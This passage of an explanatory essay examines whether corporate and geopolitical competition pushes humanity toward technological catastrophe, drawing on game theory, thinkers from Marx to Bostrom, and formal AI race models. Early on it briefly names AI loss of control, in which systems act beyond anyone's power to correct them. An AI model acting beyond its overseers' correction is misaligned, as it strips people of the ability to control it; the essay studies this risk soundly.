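# Does competition between firms and between states push humanity toward technological self-destruction?

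## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Companies compete for customers and capital, and states compete for power and for safety from one another. Both kinds of competition speed up the development of new technology. Much of that technology has made people healthier and richer, but some of it can also kill on an enormous scale. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have argued, in quite different versions, that competition drives the builders of dangerous technology to go faster and take less care than any of them would otherwise choose, and that the result could be a disaster nobody wanted.

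Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Firms that take more care with a dangerous technology lose ground to firms that take less.
2. States that hold back from a powerful technology fear domination by states that do not.
3. Each of these contests intensifies the other.
4. Technology grows more destructive faster than the means of reaching and keeping agreements improve.
5. So the risk that humanity destroys itself rises, even if no one wants that outcome.

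The four premises are empirical claims, and any of them could be false. The conclusion is only that competition increases the risk of self-destruction. An increase from one in a million to two in a million would make it true, so its importance depends largely on how large a risk the person making the argument has in mind.

### The dangers in question

Four dangers dominate the discussion. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities within hours, by decision or by mistake. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that someone has altered to spread more easily or kill more often, and they could leave a laboratory by accident or on purpose. Advanced AI could do harm in several ways: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act beyond anyone's power to correct them.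 Environmental damage, such as climate change, builds up from ordinary production and needs neither a weapon nor an accident. The dangers also feed one another. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI able to locate missiles and submarines could tempt a nuclear power to strike first. (AGI is artificial general intelligence: AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.)

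A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed 200 million people would exceed the 100-million threshold but leave more than 97 percent of humanity alive, so evidence that competition can cause a catastrophe does not by itself show that it can cause extinction.

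### How the pressure works

Suppose two coach companies run the same route. One lengthens its drivers' shifts from eight hours to ten and cuts its fares. The other loses passengers, so it lengthens its shifts to eleven. Neither owner wants exhausted drivers, and after a few rounds each company has about the same share of passengers as before. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower a standard step by step because each fears losing to a rival who lowers it first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in AI. One company cuts back its safety testing to release sooner, the others match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like while keeping roughly their old places. Firms can act on this fear before any rival has moved. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains the reasoning, a firm may expect that if it slows down,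 a rival will press ahead. Competition can also weaken values, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes conscientious actors who become less scrupulous in order to keep up.

When a tired driver hits a car, the coach company's decision harms the people in the car. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the classic case of herdsmen who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 30 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 3, and comes out 7 ahead, while the other nine lose 27 between them. Externalities matter here because they can remain even when competitors agree. Two coach companies could settle on eleven-hour shifts and still endanger everyone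 else on the road.

The argument assumes a safety–performance trade-off, which means that competitors must choose between spending time and money on advancing a technology and spending them on making it safe. If passengers checked crash records before booking, the careful company would gain customers and the premise about firms would fail.

For states, the penalty for falling behind is worse than lost sales. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to defend itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind, even if none of them is an aggressor. The political scientist Robert Jervis illustrated this in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) by comparing states with householders. A householder who bars the windows alarms only criminals, but a state that builds a navy to guard its own shipping also gains the means to raid other countries' coasts. Those countries cannot be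 sure what the ships are for, so they build ships too.

The dilemma can also take the form of a technology race, a contest to be first to develop something new, as distinct from one to pile up existing weapons. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces a state's motive to a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, even if the pause is sensible. Timing gives states another reason to race, because domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a more distant one. But the formula gives accidents no weight, so the race follows almost by definition. A government that counted its own technology among the threats to it would calculate its security differently, though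 it is uncertain whether governments do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives a plain version of the premise that competition between firms and competition between states intensify each other. He sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and expects that less rivalry between the superpowers would make the companies less cutthroat. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND, describe overlapping races among firms, states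 and researchers, with a feedback loop in which each competitor's decision to accelerate pressures the others to do the same.

The premise about agreement is that agreements improve more slowly than weapons. Laws and treaties need negotiation, public debate and usually verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping their word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that many of these social processes are slow and that nobody can speed them up at will. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar lag in knowledge, in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. The conclusion that risk rises depends on this premise, because if agreements improved as fast as weapons, the risk could hold steady even under fierce rivalry.

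### Two rivals, two tables

In a collective action problem, each actor makes the choice that is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off. For example, the households around a lake all want clean water and green lawns. One household's fertilizer hardly affects the lake, so every household fertilizes and the water goes bad.

The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither had. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Each gets a lighter punishment by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and are punished more heavily than if both had kept quiet.

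The same game can be described with two developers of a dangerous technology, A and B, in place of the suspects. Each can be careful or rush. The payoffs, where higher numbers are better, come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who caution that only the order of the numbers matters much.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

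If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A rushes. B faces the same payoffs and rushes too, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Knowing more about B's plans would not help, since A's best move is the same either way. A bare promise would not help either, because each side gains by breaking it.

The table assumes that mutual care beats mutual rushing. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 each, against 59 each for two who always choose the safe one. Those figures leave out the risk that builds up with unsafe play and can wipe out a player's earnings. Two safe players come out ahead only when that risk exceeds about 13 percent. Below that level, both players do better if both rush,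 so there is no dilemma between them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 3, because they think a lead in AI may not bring domination over everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. If B is careful, A now gets 3 whether or not it rushes, but if B rushes, A still does better by rushing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such a game as a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting still seems rational. A does better by being careful when B is careful only if the payoff for rushing alone drops below 3, say to 2. It might drop that far because the winner has to live with whatever it built in a hurry.

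| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does best by being careful if B is careful, but still does best by rushing if B rushes. Both sides prefer mutual care to any other outcome, so only doubt about what the other will do can keep them from it. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate provided it is confident that the other will. People leaving a crowded theater during a fire alarm are in the same position. Everyone gets out sooner if everyone walks, but no one wants to be the only person walking.

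A's best choice depends on p, the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3p to A on average, and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A does better by being careful if p is above one half. If being the only careful side means subjugation by an enemy, worth −2 instead of 0, then being careful is worth 5p − 2, and p must be above three quarters. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drove the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. He also saw that someone who voices a suspicion that the others will defect makes them more likely to do it.

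Writers on AI disagree about which payoff table fits. Katzke and Futerman (2024) hold that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. According to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. The distinction matters for policy because rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing whoever rushes, while in an assurance game it may be enough for each to see what the other is doing. Jervis points out that defection is no longer the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma when the same players meet again indefinitely. But a race that ends with one decisive winner may not have a second round.

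### Three claims of different strength

Someone who says that competition endangers humanity may mean that it adds some risk, that it is the main cause of the risk, or that it makes disaster likely. To illustrate the difference, suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10 percent. If the chance would be 8 percent without competition, then competition adds some risk but is not the main cause. If it would be 2 percent, competition is the main cause, but disaster is still unlikely.

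To show that competition adds some risk, a researcher needs a comparison in which rivalry changes and little else does. Experiments can provide one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who fall behind choose the unsafe option more often, though people playing a game have far less to lose than a company or a country. Records of managers who cut a safety test short because a rival was about to release would be more realistic evidence. Industries in which safety held steady or improved as the number of rivals grew would count against the claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims an effect has to establish it in the particular setting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts competitive pressure among the major forces behind human progress.

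Testing the claim that competition is the main cause requires some idea of what developers would do without rivals. Abraham and colleagues distinguish between risks that come from the technology itself and risks that come from incentives, which cooperation might remove. If developers without rivals are just as careless, out of ambition or overconfidence, then competition is not the main cause. The claim gains support if dangerous projects slow sharply once a rival drops out or signs an agreement. However, the causes are hard to separate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that competitive pressure often works through other factors, such as shorter evaluations and thinner safety margins. The same accident may also require both an engineer's mistake and a deadline that left no time to catch it.

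The claim that disaster is likely is the hardest to support, because it requires an estimate of the absolute level of risk and a reason to expect that nothing will reduce it. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were constant, it would have to be about 0.7 percent for a catastrophe to be more likely than not within a century. Agreements that collapse as the technology improves, or near misses that become more frequent, would support the claim. Rivals who repeatedly hold back, or treaties that last even after relations between the signing governments worsen, would weaken it. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence against extinction than it looks, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence because people survive to record them.

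## Who has made the argument, and where do they disagree?

Karl Marx argued in 1867 that competition made factory owners treat their workers badly, whether or not the owners were bad men. Later writers have made the same kind of argument about generals, tribes and inventors, usually to warn of a larger disaster. They describe similar traps but disagree about the cause, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

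### Capitalism or the war machine

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides the working day into two parts to explain why factories worked people for so many hours. Workers cover their own wages in the first part and produce the owner's profit in the second. If six hours cover the wage, a ten-hour day leaves four hours for the owner and a twelve-hour day leaves six. The longer day also lets an owner cut prices, so rivals have to follow, as with the coach companies' shifts. New machinery spreads in the same way, because whoever finds a cheaper method can undersell everyone who lacks it.

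Marx called this pressure the coercive laws of competition. He wrote that the harm to workers did not depend on "the will, either good or bad, of the individual capitalist", in a passage reproduced on the website In Defence of Marxism. He thought owners would look after workers' health only if society forced them to. A legal limit on hours binds every owner at once, so no owner loses by obeying it. But Marx expected the pressure to last as long as private owners competed for profit, and his full remedy was to replace private ownership with common ownership.

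His argument was about worn-out workers, not the end of humanity. Extending it to weapons is difficult because a factory law works only where a government can enforce it, and no government has authority over states.

By 1980 the Soviet bloc had abolished most private industry, yet both blocs were still building missiles. The historian E. P. Thompson, who spent much of that decade working with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, doubted that class interests could explain this. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, Thompson (1980) asked whether a tidy class analysis might find a logic in the war crisis that was not there. He used "exterminism" for whatever in a society's economy, politics and ideology pushes it toward killing multitudes, but said he was not accusing the leading actors of intending this. He thought weapons programs on both sides continued by their own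 momentum, whether diplomacy was going well or badly, as each side's engineers responded to the other's new missiles.

On this account, waiting for either government to disarm makes little sense, because both are part of the machinery. Thompson put his hopes in citizens' movements that belonged to neither bloc. Berger and Wicke (2019), in *Two Monstrous Antagonistic Structures*, describe how he and much of the New Left looked for "third ways" between the two systems. The weak point of his theory is its certainty. He wrote that the outcome "must be" extermination, but the superpowers' arsenals began to shrink in the late 1980s, which should not have happened if the system were driven only by its own momentum.

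Marxists replied within months. In *Marxism and the Missiles*, Harman (1980) shared Thompson's alarm and called resistance to a new Cold War a prime duty of socialists, but he rejected Thompson's theory. Harman's party, the British Socialist Workers Party, argued that the Soviet Union was "state capitalist", meaning that the state behaved like one enormous firm and military rivalry with the West forced it to accumulate capital, just as price competition forces a manufacturer to. If that is right, neither Soviet missiles nor Soviet industrial disasters are evidence against Marx. But this defence of Marx's diagnosis broadens the meaning of "capitalist" to include a state without private owners or a stock market. It might be simpler to blame competition itself, since competing is what makes such a state count as capitalist.

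### Selection among rivals

Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, does blame the competition, and he traces it back about ten thousand years. Hunter-gatherer bands had to stay small because they depended on whatever food nature provided. Farming removed that limit, so societies grew until they ran into one another, and nobody stood above them to settle who got what. Schmookler then asks the reader to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another. All but one want peace, and the exception wants to expand. He gives a threatened tribe four possible fates:

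- **Destruction.** The aggressor kills the tribe and settles its land, and the peaceful way of life dies with the people who practiced it. When Athens took the island of Melos in the fifth century BC, it put the men to death, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists.
- **Absorption.** The tribe survives, but the conqueror reorganizes it for the conqueror's purposes. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the British cleared much of the hill forest for estates and brought in laborers from India to work them.
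- **Withdrawal.** The tribe escapes to a jungle or a desert, and the aggressor gets the land it left. Flight only buys time, because better transport eventually brings the aggressor to the refuge as well.
- **Imitation.** The tribe defends itself successfully, which means arming and organizing as the aggressor does. Japan watched the European powers carve up Asia in the nineteenth century and industrialized to avoid the same fate.

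In each case, the habits that made the aggressor strong spread. Schmookler calls this the selection for power, defining power as the ability to get one's way against someone else's will. This selection can shape history even if nobody is obsessed with power. He compares it to the pale moths of industrial Britain, which darkened over generations without aiming to, because predators could easily spot pale wings against soot.

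Marx and Engels wrote that capitalists compel all nations to adopt their way of producing, "on pain of extinction". Schmookler replied that older empires had done the same whenever they were far ahead of the people they conquered. Rome remade Gaul and Spain, where people still speak languages derived from Latin, but it changed the Middle East much less, which was already about as well organized as Rome. Rome conquered both regions, so the size of its lead explains the difference better than its economic system does.

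This is good evidence that conquest does not need capitalism. The larger claim, that selection for power has steered civilization as a whole, is harder to support. Schmookler concedes that many changes that made societies stronger also helped them in other ways. A bigger harvest, for example, feeds children as well as soldiers. A long trend toward power therefore does not prove that selection caused it. He also concedes that brutality has drawbacks. Machiavelli thought that Florence would have ruled all of Tuscany if it had treated its neighbors more gently.

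Schmookler himself says weak societies can survive for centuries before a stronger one reaches them. But nuclear weapons and advanced AI came within decades, so careful states have had little time to die out. Imitation is the only one of his four fates that can work that fast, and it depends on what leaders believe their rivals are doing.

Schmookler's remedy is to end the anarchy between societies. In 1984 he admitted that he did not know what kind of world order should replace it, and in *Better Human Story # 5* (2017) he still spoke in general terms of reducing and then eliminating that anarchy.

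Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the idea beyond war. He uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a symbol for a system that its members all hate but cannot leave. In one of his examples, rats settle an empty island and have time to make art until their population outgrows the food supply. Rats that give up art to forage then leave more surviving young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander also finds races to the bottom in sweatshops, military budgets and cancer, and a milder trap in scientific publishing.

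Alexander lists four things that have kept this process in check. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that nobody has to fight for them. Bodies have limits, so even a slave owner gains nothing by starving the workforce. Firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. People also coordinate through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer tolerable wages while it needs pickers, but it can dismiss them all once a robot picks more cheaply. He doubts that coordination will last without the other three, and his last hope is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition permanently.

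*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander treats people as completely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 percent selfish would change the outcome. That seems right for some of his cases. Scientists who admire careful work, for example, can reward it without giving up much. The objection is much weaker against Schmookler's aggressive tribe, since one such tribe is enough to make all the others arm.

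### Missing government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins with inventions and then turns to rivalry. He compares possible discoveries to balls in an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it, and Bostrom adds that many people are competing to draw them for wealth and fame.

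His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns.
2. States have no reliable way to solve problems among themselves when their vital security is at stake.
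3. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity (more than 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

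Two of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability work through incentives. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have a reason to do it. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a single strike. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, each side might have fired first out of fear that the other would. Type-2a also includes actions that only risk devastation. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler would not wait.

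In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom supposes that an action saves each person some fraction of a year's income and that civilization falls if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many. Making people twice as resistant, so that it took 2 percent to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent. A little extra kindness therefore helps less here than *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* would suggest.

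The other two types can arise without competition. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes so easy that some fanatic is bound to attempt it, and in Type-0, a technology carries a hidden danger that even well-coordinated inventors would miss.

Bostrom sees limited promise in halting research or improving people's motives, so he turns to two larger remedies. One is preventive policing that could catch almost anyone preparing mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. The other is global governance that can hold states to an agreement even when they have strong reasons to break it.

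For an argument about competition, the second remedy matters far more. Surveillance might stop a lone bomber, but a state that watches all its citizens perfectly can still race against its neighbor. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of either remedy and warns readers not to infer his overall judgment from that omission. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, does address drawbacks, pointing to the costs of relying too heavily on governance. He also doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable.

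### Rule by elites

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) looks at those harms from the point of view of ordinary people. Kemp calls large states built on hierarchy "Goliaths" and blames them for much of what other writers attribute to anarchy. According to the Irish Times (2025), the book contains 324 case studies covering some 4,000 years, from Bronze Age empires to the breakup of Somalia. Like Schmookler, Kemp disputes Thomas Hobbes's view that life without strong rulers was miserable. One piece of his evidence, according to Publishers Weekly, is the deformed knees and toes of women in early farming societies, who spent hours grinding grain. Kemp takes such bones as a sign that most people had begun to work for others against their will.

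He also argues that many people did better once their rulers were gone. The Tyee (2025) cites his finding that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. That fits his account, but people could also have grown taller because a smaller population left more land per family, whoever was in charge.

Reviewers read Kemp's explanation of collapse in different ways. Publishers Weekly reduces it to oligarchy out of control. Ikenberry (2026), reviewing *Goliath's Curse* in *Foreign Affairs*, lists territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental degradation and poor leadership. The difference matters because an empire's overreach is often part of a contest with other states. The Tyee traces much of Kemp's analysis to the historian Peter Turchin, who holds that societies break down when members of the elite compete with one another and the gap between rich and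 poor widens. Most large states were unequal while they flourished, so inequality alone cannot explain why one of them fell when it did.

Kemp's remedy is more democracy, and he has praised Ireland's citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people deliberate on public questions. The forum post *The People's History of Collapse* draws from his book the lesson that participation makes societies more resilient. Resilience's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026) accepts his account of elite rule but complains that he does not identify the path societies need to take. A hostile column on the New Zealand site Scoop objects that blaming elites excuses everyone else, and that the crisis is not essentially political. Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes, as Kemp himself acknowledges, that nearly everyone who lived in these millennia is missing from the historical record.

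### Where the diagnoses conflict

Each remedy leaves something in place that another writer considers the main danger.

| Writer | What is to blame | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | Private owners competing for profit | Common ownership | Rivalry between states |
| Thompson | Military systems with their own momentum | Citizens' movements across the blocs | Dangerous products of private firms |
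| Schmookler | Selection for power among societies | An end to anarchy between them | Struggles over who controls the new order |
| Alexander | Any contest that rewards giving up what people value | Coordination, and finally a benevolent superintelligence | Dependence on that AI's values |
| Bostrom | Weak policing and weak global governance | Much stronger forms of both | Rulers who might abuse them |
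| Kemp | Domination by elites | Deeper democracy | Armed rivals abroad |

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to choose between these diagnoses, because several fit part of it. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, as Schmookler would predict. They kept working after Germany's defeat, which looks more like Thompson's momentum, although the war with Japan was still going on. After the war many of them favored international control of atomic energy, but by then others were making nuclear policy and gave their views little weight, which fits Kemp's complaint about elites. The profit motive explains the least, since the government ran the project and paid for it.

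If selection among rivals is the cause, abolishing capitalism would not help much. A socialist country with a hostile neighbor would still have to match the neighbor's weapons, and even if every country became socialist, their governments could keep racing one another. Kemp's remedy has a similar limit, because a democracy built the first atomic bomb, and a citizens' assembly might also have voted to build it if it believed an enemy was close to having one.

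Schmookler and Bostrom both want an authority strong enough to restrain states. But if elites are the cause of the danger, as Kemp argues, such an authority could add to it by becoming the largest Goliath of all. Its subjects could not move to a freer country, and no outside power could check it. A treaty that limited a single weapon, with inspectors who had no other powers, would give an elite much less to capture, but it would do nothing about the next black ball.

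## When does a race lead careful actors to accept shared disaster?

Bostrom's imagined physicists might have accepted a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere because they feared that Hitler would not wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much risk a team in such a position would take. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. None wants a disaster, and all know that cutting precautions makes one more likely. They cut precautions anyway, by an amount that depends largely on how close the race is and how much they mind losing.

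### How much safety a leader can afford

The model has three main ingredients:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building the technology. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum.
- **Safety level** is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI turns out well if the team wins.
- **Enmity** is how much a team minds another team winning. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

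A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus the level of enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader 0.3 ahead, and call the leader's safety level s. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's AI turns out well with probability s, so the laggard gets s × (1 − enmity) on average. The laggard could instead overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under s − 0.3, which would give it almost s − 0.3. Overtaking pays if

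s − 0.3 > s × (1 − enmity)

which simplifies to s > 0.3 ÷ enmity. A leader that takes more precautions than this loses the race, and one that takes fewer runs a needless risk. For any lead, then:

leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

If enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution and the race is harmless. The laggard builds nothing in any of these cases, but in the first two the leader has to cut corners because the laggard could overtake it.

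Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and average it over all the leads that chance might produce. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average lead between two teams is one third. The average risk is then 67 percent at enmity 1 and 42 percent at enmity 0.5. With five teams, the best two tend to be closer together, so the average lead falls to one sixth and the risk at enmity 1 rises to 83 percent.

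The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams under three assumptions about what they know. When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less, because precautions can never change a team's score by more than 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capability up to 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
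| **Enmity 1, capability up to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, capability up to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and teams that know everyone's take risks when they are close in capability. Which of these is worse depends on the other settings. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk instead of raising it, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against a larger field.

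### Races with some luck in them

The model makes two extreme assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both. In its version, a higher score only improves a team's chance of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness controls by how much.

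Less decisive races are generally safer, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Rivals who learn this may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut precautions. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, so open information is more dangerous than private information. When luck plays a larger role, the first effect is usually stronger and openness makes the race safer. In the 2013 model, inspections that reveal each side's progress would be a bad idea when enmity is high.

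The race is more dangerous if the losers' technology can cause disasters too. Losers tend to be the less capable teams, which take fewer precautions, and every team has an incentive to leave safety to the others.

Both models fit a definition of competitive pressure as how much a little extra effort raises a competitor's chance of winning while its rival's effort stays the same. In a lottery where each person has one ticket, there is no pressure because extra effort doesn't improve anyone's chances. Pressure is also low for a runner who is a mile ahead or behind, and highest when two runners are side by side near the finish. When one runner's extra effort raises their chance of winning, it lowers the other's by the same amount, so together they can put in too much effort even if each risks only their own health.

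### Desperate laggards

Real competitors can wait and learn, but a model in which they choose a safety level only once leaves this out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that gradually come to understand a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival ends the race first.

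A laggard has only crude technology, so anything it deploys is risky. If it hates losing and its crude version has a fair chance of working, it deploys anyway. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope, it holds back while it is behind. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because both sides have something worth deploying. The leader may also take more risk when it faces a desperate laggard, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

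Under some conditions, Stafford and colleagues can calculate exactly how low enmity must be for both states to wait until the technology is safe. Enmity multiplied by the performance of the crude version must be no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment. If that risk is 1 percent and the crude version's performance is one half, enmity can be no higher than 0.04, and very few rival powers would mind each other's success so little.

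In the same model, small safety improvements can make disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, and never do if the risk is above about 20 percent. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would start deploying a version they would otherwise have held back. Larger improvements do reduce the danger, as does lowering enmity, which never increases the risk anywhere in the model. These results describe the best case, because where several outcomes are possible, the calculation uses the one with the least risk.

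### Two models with opposite conclusions

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the prospect of even a very severe disaster would not frighten everyone into stopping. Suppose that an AI system is worth 20 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10. It has an 80 percent chance of working safely, and otherwise it causes a disaster in which each side loses 100.

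- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Both options have an expected loss, but deploying first is better by 6. If the loss from the disaster is 200 instead of 100, the two values become −34 and −40, and the difference is still 6. Each side suffers the disaster whoever causes it, so its size does not affect the difference. Tan calls the range in which a side deploys despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it covers any prize between 12.5 and 37.5. Doubling the disaster loss to 200 raises the top of the range to 62.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

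Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back. The harm from nuclear war therefore counts against striking instead of canceling out.

The incentive to race grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose that a developer gives itself an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival only 70 percent. Its expected loss from disaster if the rival goes first is now 30 instead of 20, so the advantage of deploying first grows from 6 to 16. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 200, the advantage rises to 26. Fear of disaster thus adds to the incentive to hurry, and the people most worried about the technology may race hardest. Tan suggests sharing the prize, which in the original example would mean guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of it. Tan also proposes making developers post a deposit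 that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice one side's loss from the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although its two firms care only about profit and no government restrains them. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to a maximum and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, at less than that maximum speed. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

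Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk is the same however far the technology is ahead. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by 5 percent and there is no risk. Three cases follow:

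- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, racing is worth more than the safety they would gain, and no lasting pause holds.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, each firm slows down if it expects the other to do the same, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 10 percent, racing regardless is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races on, because only the leader's technology creates the risk.

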